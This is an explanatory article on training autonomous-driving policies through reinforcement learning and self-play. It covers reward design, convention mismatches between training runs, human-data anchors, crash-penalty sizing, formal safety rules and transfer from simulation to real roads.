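The team also suggests putting more of the traffic code into the reward. To close the red-light loophole, it proposes an additional penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red. Extending the line across the whole road would also close the loophole, but it would penalise cars that are properly leaving the junction in the other lane. The additional penalty would need an exemption for cars that entered before the light changed, so designers would have to define exactly when a car has entered.

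The team proposes a penalty for driving past a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk. *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025) describes a simulation with a similar rule. A car loses 30 points for entering a zebra crossing without yielding to a nearby pedestrian, and the penalty for a collision is 40. Pedestrians lose half a point for every second they take to arrive. If drivers lose points at the same rate, they lose only 5 by stopping for ten seconds, so yielding is clearly the better choice.

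There is some reason to expect such penalties to work in the Tartu system, because its drivers respond to the penalties it already has. Pairs of drivers who both had a collision weight below 0.1 accounted for 1 per cent of pairs on the road but 8 per cent of collisions. Drivers with a very low penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but raising the penalty above a quarter of the maximum made no further difference, so a penalty for failing to yield might not need precise tuning either.

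Yielding at a side road is harder to score. Suppose a car pulls out and the car on the main road slows from 50 to 45 km/h. It may have slowed for the first car, for a bend or for a pedestrian. If the reward treats every such slowdown as a failure to yield, cars may wait at the line far too long. If it counts only hard braking, they may learn to pull out whenever other cars can avoid them by braking gently. Sony AI had the same difficulty writing rules to decide who had caused a collision. The Tartu team therefore also considers learning this kind of behaviour from human driving.

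The team also plans to train with hidden objects and detection errors, because a real car's sensors miss things. If Pal and colleagues are right, this may make the cars rely more on lights and stop lines, but the cars could still settle on an order of priority that differs from Estonian law.

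## Driving styles that people cannot predict, and a small dose of human data

When two Tartu cars met at a side road, the one without right of way often went first, but they never collided because both ran the same policy. A human on the main road would have expected the other car to wait. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies relied too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation. A policy that drives very well among its copies can be dangerous among people because it relies partly on habits that only the copies share.

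### Two conventions and a crash

Take again the game in which two oncoming drivers each keep left or keep right. Both get 1 point if they choose the same convention, and both lose 10 if they don't. Suppose a share q of all drivers keep right. On average, a driver who keeps right then scores

q × 1 − (1 − q) × 10 = 11q − 10,

and one who keeps left scores 1 − 11q. Keeping right is better whenever q is above one half.

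Early in training, drivers choose almost at random. If 52 per cent keep right, keeping right scores −4.28 and keeping left −4.72, so training makes keeping right slightly more common. This increases its advantage, and eventually everyone keeps right. A second run that starts with 48 per cent keeping right ends with everyone on the left. An even split is also an equilibrium, but any small deviation from it grows. Both runs finish with a perfect score, so neither team of designers would notice that their drivers crash when they meet drivers from the other run.

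This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game. Such a game has a value v, the highest average result that the first player can guarantee. If the two players take their strategies from different equilibria, the first player's strategy still guarantees at least v and the second player's still holds the first to at most v, so the average result is exactly v. In matching pennies, a player who chooses at random averages 0 against every opponent, whereas a driver who always keeps right is guaranteed nothing better than −10.

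In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) simulated traffic with ten cars on a grid, each seeing only the squares nearby. Some training runs produced cars that kept left, and others cars that kept right. The cars scored well with partners from their own run and worse with partners that used the other convention.

The two researchers then gave the cars a few recorded moves from the group they would join, and added a term to the training objective for matching these moves. Self-play now usually found the group's convention. Imitating the moves without self-play worked badly because there were too few to learn to drive from.

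The road game shows why so little data can be enough. When driving on the left and on the right are equally common, neither side has an advantage, so a slight push towards the right decides the outcome, and the reward then keeps everyone there. The cars can learn to drive without the recorded moves, which only have to settle which of the equally good conventions they adopt.

Other games have the same problem. Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe, is zero-sum, but the guarantee holds only for two players. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent without human data for a version in which players can't talk to each other (*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, 2021). The agent was superhuman in a two-player variant. In the full game, six copies easily outplayed a single agent trained on human games, but a single copy did poorly against six of those agents.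 *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) cites similar results for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which self-play agents work badly with people.

Distelzweig and colleagues found that their self-play driving policy caused the fewest collisions when it drove among copies of itself and the most when it drove among replayed human drivers. When they added reward terms for comfort and staying in lane, the gap between driving among copies and driving among cars that follow a simple traffic formula widened.

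### Why discounting makes drivers hurry

Self-play drivers also tend to go much faster than people. A person usually wants to arrive on time, but a policy that maximises discounted return gains from every second it saves.

Cornelisse and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The scenes are short, so their self-play cars took 38 steps on average, or 3.8 seconds. After 38 steps, the reward is worth 0.99³⁸, or 0.68, compared with 0.53 after a calmer drive of 64 steps.

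Suppose the calm drive is perfectly safe, while the fast one has a probability p of crashing halfway, at a cost of 1 point. The fast drive's return is

(1 − p) × 0.683 − p × 0.826,

which is higher than 0.526 as long as p is below about 10 per cent. The driver therefore gains by rushing even if it crashes on one trip in eleven. The trained cars crashed much less often than this, but the calculation shows how much danger the reward would tolerate to save 2.6 seconds.

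The pressure to hurry depends on the discount factor. This example's factor removes about 10 per cent of a reward's value per second. Gigaflow's removes about 0.3 per cent, so its drivers have much less to gain from hurrying, although a long enough red light can still make waiting the worse choice. Designers can't simply remove discounting, because returns would then depend on events much further in the future and be harder to learn from.

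Another cause, according to *SPACeR*, is that some simulators reward cars only when they reach the goal and then remove them. This encourages the cars to accelerate unnaturally towards the goal and gives them no reason to arrive at a speed that would let them continue safely.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues published their remedy in June 2026 and revised the paper in October. They call it "spiced" self-play because it adds a small amount of human data to a method that otherwise uses none.

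The researchers first trained a network to copy human driving, using 200 nine-second recordings, or 30 minutes in total, from a public dataset released by Waymo, the robotaxi company. They used only the movements of Waymo's own car, which an expert was driving by hand. The resulting network, called the anchor, drove poorly. In replayed traffic, it reached its goal without crashing or leaving the road in only 37 per cent of scenes.

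A second network then learned through self-play. It received +1 for coming within two metres of its goal and −1 for crashing or leaving the road. The reward had no terms for comfort, speed, lanes or traffic lights. Training covered 20 billion decisions, or about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

During self-play, a penalty kept the policy close to the anchor. Training minimised

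L = L_PPO + (λ/M) Σ D_KL(τ(·|o) ‖ π(·|o)).

L_PPO is the usual terms of PPO, the algorithm that Gigaflow also uses. The sum runs over the M situations in a batch, and o is what the car observes. τ gives the anchor's action probabilities, and π gives the policy's. The constant λ, here 0.075, sets the strength of the penalty.

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities fits another:

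D_KL(τ ‖ π) = Σ τ(a) × ln(τ(a) / π(a)).

It is zero when the two agree. It becomes large when the policy almost never takes an action that the anchor takes often.

Suppose a car approaches a junction where it can yield or go. The anchor yields with a probability of 0.8 and goes with a probability of 0.2, while the policy does each half the time. The divergence is

0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193.

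| Policy yields | Policy goes | KL divergence | Penalty (× 0.075) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.19 | 0.014 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.36 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 99% | 3.19 | 0.24 |

The policy can therefore go more often than the anchor does if this earns enough reward, but never yielding incurs a very large penalty. Training applies the penalty in every situation the policy reaches, including some that never occur in the recordings, where the anchor may be unreliable.

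The 30-minute figure covers only the demonstrations. The simulated scenes also took their roads, starting positions and goals from up to 50,000 recordings, totalling about 125 hours. Each goal was the place where the recorded road user ended up. With the same 30-minute anchor, the at-fault collision rate fell from 14 per cent when the policy trained on ten scenes to 0.7 per cent when it trained on 50,000.

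### What improved and what did not

The main test used 10,000 new scenes. The policy drove one car, and everyone else followed their recorded paths.

| Measure | Self-play alone | With an anchor | Human driving behind the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes with an at-fault collision | 2.1% | 0.7% | 30 minutes |
| Scenes with an at-fault collision | 2.1% | 0.6% | 3 hours |
| Share of collisions above 15 mph | 23.3% | 2.0% | Probably 3 hours |
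| Average length of a drive | 38 steps | 64 steps | Not specified |

The 15 mph (24 km/h) threshold is the sudden change in the car's velocity on impact, and the risk of serious injury rises considerably above it. Cornelisse and colleagues don't name the anchor behind the severity figures, but that policy's collision rate of 0.6 per cent matches the 3-hour anchor. The policy had only 62 collisions, so 2.0 per cent is about one crash, and the percentage could easily differ in another sample. But the worst impact also halved, from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second, so the cars probably did crash more gently.

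The longer drives also brought the cars closer to human timing. Without an anchor, a car's position differed from the human driver's by an average of 13.3 metres along the route but only 2.4 metres to the side, so it mostly took a similar path at a different speed. The anchor reduced these errors to 5.6 and 1.3 metres. In the team's videos, the anchored cars also keep larger gaps, cut in less often and yield at junctions. The team picked these videos as illustrations, so they are weaker evidence than the measurements.

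With the 30-minute anchor, the car left the road in 1.4 per cent of drives, up from 0.6 per cent. The weak anchor may be partly responsible, and so may the simulator's limited set of movements. When the team replayed real human drives using those movements, 1.2 per cent of them also counted as leaving the road. The human data changed how often the cars reached their goals far less than it changed how they got there. When every car ran the policy, the overall score, which is the share of cars that reach their goal without crashing or leaving the road, went from 0.967 to 0.968.

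Imitation alone needed much more data and still produced more crashes. A model trained on 52 days of recordings caused collisions in 1.6 per cent of scenes with replayed traffic, and 6 per cent of its cars collided when it controlled all the traffic. Yet it scored highest for realism on Waymo's comparison with recorded traffic, at 0.755, against 0.725 for the anchored policy and 0.680 for self-play alone.

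The team also tested the policies in the 200 scenes where the recorded paths crossed most often. The other cars either replayed recorded human driving or followed a traffic formula that made them brake for a car in front. The table shows the share of drives with an at-fault collision.

| Human driving behind the anchor | Replayed humans | Cars following a formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% |
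| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |

Each figure has a standard error of 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. Every anchor clearly helps when the car drives among replayed human drivers. When the other cars react to it, the 3-hour anchor makes no clear difference, and the overall score is 0.893 without an anchor and 0.890 with either of the two smaller anchors. The main result is therefore less certain for traffic that responds to the car.

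### A large model as the anchor

*SPACeR* (October 2025) uses far more human data. Its anchor is a large model trained on Waymo's recordings to predict the next short movement of every road user. This model takes the whole scene as input, while the policy receives only its own surroundings.

The system also has a KL penalty, D_KL(π ‖ τ), but with the two sets of probabilities in the opposite order to Cornelisse and colleagues' version. In the junction example, the anchor yields 80 per cent of the time. A policy that always yields has a divergence of ln(1 / 0.8), or 0.22, under the system's penalty. Under Cornelisse and colleagues' version the divergence is infinite, because the policy never takes the action that the anchor takes in the other 20 per cent of cases. Their version therefore pushes the policy to keep the whole range of human behaviour, while the system's penalty lets a driver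 settle on one common human habit and mainly penalises actions that people almost never take.

On the realism test, self-play alone scored 0.710, *SPACeR* 0.741 and the best imitation model 0.766. *SPACeR*'s policy is about 50 times smaller than the imitation model and simulates nearly ten times as many scenes per second. Speed matters because the developers mainly want realistic traffic for testing other driving software.

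They also tried rewarding each action according to its probability under the large model. This added little and made the driving less varied, so most of the gain came from the KL penalty. With that penalty, they could remove the reward for reaching the goal without losing realism, which also removes a main incentive to hurry.

The anchor didn't have to be very good. When the developers used a much smaller model as the anchor, one that scored only 0.636 for realism, the resulting policy still scored 0.732. Cornelisse and colleagues' anchor was also a poor driver. Both results fit the idea that human data mostly guides self-play towards one of several workable styles.

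Realism scores can penalize a policy for driving that is just as legitimate as the recorded driver's. In one scene, the simulated car was marked down for driving straight on where the recorded car had turned into a car park. The scores can also reward a policy for reproducing collisions that never happened but appear in the recordings because of sensor errors.

### New cities without local recordings

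Human driving data can teach a policy conventions that are wrong in a new place. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, trained a policy to imitate drivers in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, and tested it on simulated Boston streets. In one scene, a car still kept left and hit an oncoming car head-on after 3.6 seconds.

The NOMAD system starts with such an imitation policy and continues training it through self-play on a map of the new city. It needs rough information such as speed limits and traffic density, but no recorded drives from that city. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for crashing or leaving the road, and a KL penalty keeps the policy close to the original one.

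When the cars moved from Boston to Singapore, the share that reached their goals rose from 42 to over 90 per cent, and realism improved from 0.68 to about 0.765. The cars switched to the correct side of the road although nobody had shown them any Singapore traffic, probably because the simulator placed cars and goals in lanes whose direction came from the map.

Driving on the left was only a small part of the problem. When the team mirrored the Singapore map so that traffic kept right, the unadapted Boston policy's success rate rose by less than two percentage points. The largest gain came from learning Singapore's roads, some of which are narrower than Boston's. Failures that involved leaving the road fell from 36.0 to 0.9 per cent of drives.

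Self-play on the Singapore map without human data reached the goal 99 per cent of the time, more often than NOMAD, but its realism levelled off at 0.65 to 0.70. As in Cornelisse and colleagues' results, the anchor mainly improved the style of driving.

To test for the problem in the left-or-right game, Wang and colleagues also trained five policies separately and paired each with every other. Mixed pairs did as well as pairs of copies of the same policy, and at one stage of training both kinds succeeded 94.3 per cent of the time. The team attributes this to the shared human anchor. The map may also have helped, since it already fixes the direction of every lane, and the test did not include policies without an anchor for comparison.

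A map can't show how long local drivers wait before pushing into a queue, or whether they let others merge. NOMAD tends to keep the driving style of its original city unless the new map gives it a reason to change. The NOMAD paper lists local driving culture as an unsolved problem.

### Human anchors or better rewards and more scale?

The best argument for human data is that some conventions are arbitrary, and a system can't learn which ones people use by practicing only with copies of itself. Small amounts of human data are also easy to obtain. Cornelisse and colleagues used far less computing power and a much simpler reward than Gigaflow's team. Distelzweig and colleagues' results are further evidence against relying on scale alone.

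The best argument against adding human data is that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' Gigaflow succeeded among recorded human drivers after training in varied simulated traffic with no human data. Designers can also read and change a reward term, but they can't easily tell which habits a network has copied from people, and some of those habits are bad. Many conventions don't have to be learned from recordings. The law states which side to drive on and who must wait at a stop line, so designers can put these rules into the map or the reward, as Gigaflow's designers did with lane direction.

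However, the two approaches solve different problems. Practice with many kinds of drivers prepares a car for surprising behaviour by others, but the car may still surprise them by braking, merging or pulling out at moments when no human would. Rewards teach written rules well, and human data seems better suited to unwritten ones, such as how large a gap to leave.

Cornelisse and colleagues suggest borrowing from Gigaflow, for example by adding drivers who fail to notice others. They also suggest occasionally using the anchor as an opponent. None of these studies trained an anchored policy at Gigaflow's scale, so it is unclear how much an anchor would still help at that scale.

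Distelzweig and colleagues tried a third approach, in which a conventional planner drives by default. The planner considers 15 ways of following its lane, and the self-play policy takes over only if each of them would cause a crash, leave the road or make no progress. In 1,000 difficult scenes with replayed human traffic, this combination scored 52 out of 100, compared with 37 for the self-play policy alone and 21 for the planner alone. Hand-written rules can therefore make up for some of self-play's weaknesses without human demonstrations, though a score of 52 still leaves many failures.

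### Replayed drivers do not react

The results with human traffic all come from recordings, in which the other drivers follow the same path whatever the tested car does. If the car pulls out in front of someone who would have braked, the recorded car hits it, and the test counts a crash that might never have happened. The test can also be too lenient. A car that creeps forward and stops again might confuse a real driver into swerving or pulling out, but the test would not show this because the recorded paths are fixed.

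An experiment by Cornelisse and colleagues shows how misleading testing against replayed traffic can be. Policies they trained directly against replayed human drivers caused collisions in only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of scenes with replayed traffic, fewer than any of the policies trained by spiced self-play. When the same policies drove among copies of themselves, the rate rose to 0.8 to 1.2 per cent. They had become very good at avoiding traffic that never responds, which is a different skill from cooperating with traffic that does.

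NOMAD's success rate also fell when the other cars were recordings, which could not react to it. Wang and colleagues suggest that its cars had learned to merge in ways that work only if others make room. Cars that follow a traffic formula do react, but they are more uniform and predictable than people.

None of these systems has therefore been tested on cooperation with living drivers, and Cornelisse and colleagues say it is an open question how far their results carry over to the road. Research on Diplomacy has gone further. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* describes a 200-game tournament in which agents trained with a human anchor played against people, including experts, and did well. Unlike recorded drivers, those people could respond to the agents' moves, change their plans and take advantage of mistakes.

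## From simulation to real roads: rare crashes, safety limits and first tests

Gigaflow and the later self-play drivers learned to drive in simulation, but a real car had already learned a simple task by trial and error. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) at Wayve, a British self-driving company, taught it to follow a lane in about 15 minutes, with a safety driver in the car to catch every mistake. Mistakes are more dangerous in city traffic, so serious ones have to be very rare, which makes them hard to learn from.

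### A car that learned on a private road

The car was a Renault Twizy, a two-seater weighing 500 kg. Its network took in images from one forward camera and the car's speed and steering angle, then chose a new steering angle and a target speed. The reward was the car's forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver took over or the car went faster than 10 km/h. The car therefore earned more reward the further it drove without help. While the driver steered back to the middle of the lane for the next attempt, the onboard computer updated the network.

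| Policy | Training | Distance driven in training | Takeovers in 250 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random steering | None | – | 34 |
| Straight ahead at a constant speed | None | – | 11 |
| Learned from raw images | 35 episodes, 37 minutes | 299 m | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 episodes, 15 minutes | 196 m | 0 |

The most successful version turned each picture into a short list of numbers before learning from it. It completed the 250-metre road after driving less than that distance in training.

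The experiment showed that reinforcement learning can work on a real car with a camera, but it showed little about driving in traffic. The team first tuned the method in a simulator, then trained and tested the car on the same road and reported each version's best performance. The car had no destination and never had to deal with other vehicles. When another driver wanted to use the road, the team could stop the episode and erase it from training.

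Kendall and colleagues also point out that feedback gets scarcer as the car improves. A car early in training that leaves its lane every 20 metres gets constant correction, but a car that makes one serious mistake every 100,000 km learns very little about such mistakes from most of its driving.

### How large must a crash penalty be?

When the Twizy failed, it lost only the reward it could have earned by driving on. A crash in traffic needs a larger penalty. To check whether a reward function penalizes crashes enough, Knox and colleagues extended their comparison with a parked car by looking for the crash probability at which driving and staying parked have the same average return.

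Suppose a completed trip earns 1 point, a crash costs 1 point and a parked car gets 0. If the car crashes with probability q, driving is worth

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q

on average. This is zero when q is one half, so under this reward a car that crashes on 49 per cent of its trips does better than one that stays parked. With a penalty of r points, the two are equal when q = 1 / (1 + r). The table converts this into distance for ten-kilometre trips, assuming as Knox and colleagues do that a crash happens halfway.

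| Crash penalty | Crash probability at which driving equals parking | Distance per crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 15 km |
| 9 | 1 in 10 | 95 km |
| 999 | 1 in 1,000 | about 10,000 km |
| 999,999 | 1 in a million | about 10 million km |

American drivers average one police-reported crash per 829,000 km. For a reward function to score staying parked higher than driving less safely than that, its crash penalty would have to be about 83,000 times as large as its reward for a trip.

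Under even the strictest of the nine published reward functions that Knox and colleagues checked, driving would score higher than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk teenager. One reason may be that researchers choose rewards by trial and error. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward until the car drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way may suit the algorithm and amount of training used during tuning but have unknown effects with others.

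However, the method identifies only the most dangerous driving that a reward function ranks above parking. Training can find a much safer policy, because a car can often avoid a crash while giving up very little reward. Gigaflow's harshest penalty for a crash at 10 metres per second was 4 points, equal to the reward for four waypoints, yet its cars drove over 3 million km between incidents when driving among copies of themselves.

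The size of the penalty matters more when driving safely takes longer, because discounting gives drivers a reason to hurry. A Gigaflow driver with 3 points still to earn and a crash penalty of 4 gains by accepting an extra crash risk of up to about 1 in 1,300 to save 0.3 seconds. Such choices may be rare in a simulator that provides every car's exact position, but a real car faces one whenever it passes a parked van that could be hiding a pedestrian.

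### One crash in a million trips

Raising the penalty creates another problem, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) worked out for a car learning to overtake in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. Ordinary attempts score between −1 and 1, and a crash scores −r. Crashes with probability p lower the average return by pr. If p is one in a million and r is 1,000, that is only 0.001 points, which a more reckless policy would make up by completing slightly more overtakes. For the crash risk to matter as much as ordinary success and failure, r has to be at least about 1/p, or a million.

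But a penalty this large makes the return extremely erratic. Its variance is at least

pr² − (pr + 1 − p)².

With r = 1/p, this is about 1/p − 4, so a crash probability of one in a million gives a variance of about a million. The standard deviation is then about 1,000, although ordinary attempts differ by at most 2 points. Estimating the average return to within 0.1 points would take around 100 million attempts. Learning is even harder because the algorithm must work out how small changes to the network affect that average.

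Waiting for crashes is also slow. A car with this crash rate has a 37 per cent chance of completing a million attempts without crashing, in which case it learns nothing from the penalty. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered reducing the variance in the usual way, by subtracting an estimate of the expected return, but concluded that the estimate would be just as erratic.

Testing has the same difficulty. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), the same three researchers, by then writing for the driver-assistance company Mobileye, put the rate of fatal accidents at about one per million hours of human driving. Showing with any statistical confidence that a self-driving car matches that rate would take more than 48 million km of test driving at 48 km/h. They expect society to demand machines a thousand times safer than people, which would take 48 billion km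 to show. In principle, testing would have to start again after every change to the software that plans the car's movements.

### Learned choices inside fixed limits

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore stopped relying on the reward for safety. A learned policy makes the strategic choices, which they call "Desires". It sets a target speed and a position across the road, and decides whether to give way to each nearby vehicle, go ahead of it or keep clear of it. A conventional planner then looks for the best path over the next second that fits these choices, rejecting any path that leaves the road or comes too close to where it expects another vehicle to be. If the learned policy makes a poor choice about whom to let in, the planner should stop that choice from causing a crash.

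The team tried this in a simulation of two roads that merge and then separate, so cars from both sides have to cross over. The policy first imitated human drivers and then improved through self-play, with two groups of cars taking turns to learn. The team called the result a demonstration, because others could not reproduce it without the company's software and data.

The 2017 paper turned the fixed limits into a set of formal rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. They cover following distance, cutting in, right of way, places with poor visibility and avoiding crashes that others cause. The minimum following distance is

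d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B,

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind, u is the speed of the car in front and ρ is the response time. The car behind may accelerate by up to a during the response time, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. B is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

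Suppose both cars travel at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the response time is half a second, a is 2 metres per second squared, b is 4 and B is 8. Then

d = 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1 ≈ 25.7 metres.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that keeps this distance, and brakes as required when it gets too close, will never rear-end the car in front, provided the assumptions hold. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance becomes 28.5 metres, and a car following at 25.7 metres could hit it. Designers could more cautiously assume that the car ahead might stop instantly, which raises the distance to about 40 metres, but such a defensive car would hold up traffic. The researchers therefore want regulators to set the assumed values.

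The formula also takes the positions and speeds of both cars as given. If the sensors miss a stopped lorry, the planner can't calculate a safe distance from it. The 2017 paper proposes at least two independent sensing systems, so that both would have to miss the same object. This works only to the extent that their failures are independent, and heavy rain or fog could affect several sensors at once. Even with perfect sensing, RSS aims only to ensure that the car never causes a crash. Other drivers can still hit it, for example when it is boxed in on a motorway.

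These are serious limits, but engineers can at least inspect the assumptions and argue about them. Assumptions about the driver ahead are much harder to identify in a neural network trained only on a crash penalty.

### Making rare events common

Mass simulation is another way to reduce the variance, because designers can choose how often dangerous situations occur. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van on one trip in 100,000, and the policy hits the child one time in ten, which makes one crash per million trips. If the simulator puts the child in every trip, the policy crashes on one trip in ten. A penalty of 10 points then lowers the average return by 1 point, as a penalty of a million points did at the original crash rate, but pr² falls from a million to 10.

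Wu and colleagues, at the simulation company Applied Intuition, built TerraZero around this idea. They argue that recorded driving is mostly routine and contains few of the situations that show whether a car is ready for the road. Their simulator fills real road maps with traffic cones, crashed vehicles, parked buses and pedestrians who cross in the middle of a block. Rowe and colleagues add that self-play produces many dangerous encounters by itself, because the other drivers keep changing their behaviour as they learn.

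Too much training on hazards could make a car too cautious. If every van in training has a child behind it, the policy may learn to crawl past all vans. TerraZero's results on InterPlan, the benchmark with construction zones and jaywalkers, are consistent with this. On the larger version of the test, it scored 95.5 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions but only 67.1 for progress along the route. The scenes are also hard to get through, so the low progress score doesn't prove that the training made the policy too cautious.

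The best objection to relying on simulation is that it can leave out events its designers did not think of. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a simulator that predicts one policy's accident rate almost perfectly. The developers then switch to a new policy that, very occasionally, causes a crash by confusing human drivers with odd behavior. If the simulated drivers don't get confused in the same way, those crashes won't occur in the simulation. Accurate predictions for one policy therefore don't show that the simulator will be accurate for the next.

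This is a strong argument against treating simulated distance as proof of safety. At the Gigaflow team's estimated cost per kilometre, simulating 48 billion km would cost about $240,000, but the result would be only as reliable as the simulated drivers. The argument is weaker against training in simulation, where the hazards need only be realistic enough to teach useful skills.

### From lists of objects to camera images

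TerraZero's policy, like Gigaflow's, receives lists of nearby objects, not camera images. Several systems published in 2026 try to transfer what such policies learn to systems that use cameras.

In Rowe and colleagues' system, Gigapixel, a student policy learns to drive from very simple drawings in which cars are boxes and lanes are flat strips. Its teacher was trained through self-play and is given every object's exact position. The student drives all the cars, and the teacher computes what it would have done in each situation the student reaches. The student learns to copy the teacher's actions, including how to recover from its own mistakes. In a comparison using a small network, this took roughly 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning directly from the images.

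To switch to real cameras, the team froze the part of the student that plans the path and retrained only the part that reads images. They paired real photographs with simple drawings of the same scenes and trained the network to represent both in the same way. Without this matching, one version's score on HUGSIM, a simulator built from photographs of real streets, fell from 33.2 to 18.5.

Gigapixel's main version scored 38.5 on HUGSIM, compared with 35.7 for the same type of network trained to imitate people. But on the most extreme routes, the imitator scored 32.5 and Gigapixel only 21.6. The imitator tended to drive fast, which happened to get it away from cars programmed to cause a collision, while Gigapixel gave way and often got stuck. Gigapixel's collisions were much gentler, averaging 1.95 metres per second against 5.27, so the imitator's higher score on these routes doesn't mean it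 drove more safely.

*Pictura* (2026), from the car-parts maker Valeo, shows that a policy can learn through self-play directly from drawn images if the simulator is fast enough. Its cars drove about 35 million km in training and performed almost as well as a policy that received exact positions. But the images were simplified drawings, and *TerraTransfer++* (2026) notes that such a policy needs a further stage of training before it can use real cameras. *TerraTransfer++* and its predecessor, *TerraTransfer* (2026), keep the decision-making part of a self-play policy and train new networks to supply its input from camera images.

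*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report by the driving team at the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi, also uses a teacher and a student. The teacher, DriveRL, trained for about 21 hours on 96 GPUs. Its reward multiplies six scores for safety, compliance and comfort, so good scores on some can't make up for a very bad score on another. At test time, the teacher can compare up to 64 possible actions by simulating the next second. This search, like AlphaGo Zero's, uses a network's estimate of future reward. It raised the average score on nuPlan only from 93.0 to 93.6.

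The student, DriveZero, plans from four cameras. A version whose training data included an extra 237,000 simulated scenes scored 46.6 on HUGSIM, well above Gigapixel, and completed about 55 per cent of its routes on average. On NAVSIM, a test that scores short planned paths in recorded scenes, it scored 95.3, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers in the recordings. Its components put this result in perspective:

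| NAVSIM component | Human driver | DriveZero, with the extra simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | 100 | 99.2 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 100 | 99.4 |
| Keeping a safe time to collision | 100 | 97.3 |
| Comfort | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Progress | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| Total | 94.8 | 95.3 |

DriveZero scored higher than the human drivers only because it made more progress, and it did slightly worse than they did on all three safety measures. The Xiaomi team shows scenes in which the human hesitated although the road ahead was clear, so some of the extra progress is probably useful. But a passenger might not accept even a small rise in collisions for it.

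Another of the team's experiments shows that the teacher helped by demonstrating extra routes. A smaller student scored 93.9 when it copied the recorded human paths and 93.6 when it copied the teacher's paths for the same trips. It reached 94.4 only when the teacher also demonstrated how to drive to other destinations from the same starting points. Designers can have a simulated teacher demonstrate as many routes as they want, beyond the single route in each human recording.

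None of these systems learns by copying human drivers' paths, but they still use recordings to different degrees:

| System | Sees camera images | What it takes from recorded driving |
|---|---|---|
| Gigapixel | Yes | Starting scenes, the movements of pedestrians and cyclists, and real photographs |
| TerraZero | No | Road maps |
| DriveRL, the Xiaomi teacher | No | Starting scenes, some of the traffic, and goals based on where the recorded car went |
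| DriveZero, the Xiaomi student | Yes | Real photographs, and scenes in which the teacher demonstrates |

All four can therefore be accurately described as trained without human demonstrations, but most of them did use human data. DriveRL, for example, chooses how to reach a goal, but during training a human driver's route determined where that goal was.

### First drives in real traffic

The Xiaomi team has also put DriveRL, a policy trained without human demonstrations, on a small fleet of cars and tested it in real traffic, including on a crowded city street. Sisask and colleagues hope to test such a policy in real traffic in Tartu.

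The cars ran the teacher, which needs lists of objects as input, rather than the camera-only student. Separate onboard systems detected other road users, mapped the lanes and supplied the route. The team trained this version of DriveRL on scenes from the company's own driving logs and included some of the errors that the sensors make. The team also used self-play, because replayed or rule-based traffic doesn't respond as real drivers do. Self-play had made little difference on nuPlan, where the other cars follow a simple formula, so a benchmark like this can miss a skill that matters on the road.

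The team published a video but did not report how many cars took part, how far they drove or how often a person had to take over. The test shows that the policy can operate in dense traffic, but not how often it would crash. A fleet would have to drive about 2.5 million km without a police-reported crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate of such crashes is below the American average.

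Reinforcement learning usually has a smaller part in systems that drive from cameras. *TerraTransfer* describes the conventional method, in which developers first train a network to imitate recordings from a large fleet and may then improve it with reinforcement learning. This general account doesn't establish how any particular company trains its driverless taxis. Rowe and colleagues left out human demonstrations to find out how far self-play could get alone, but they expect the most capable real-world policies to use both.
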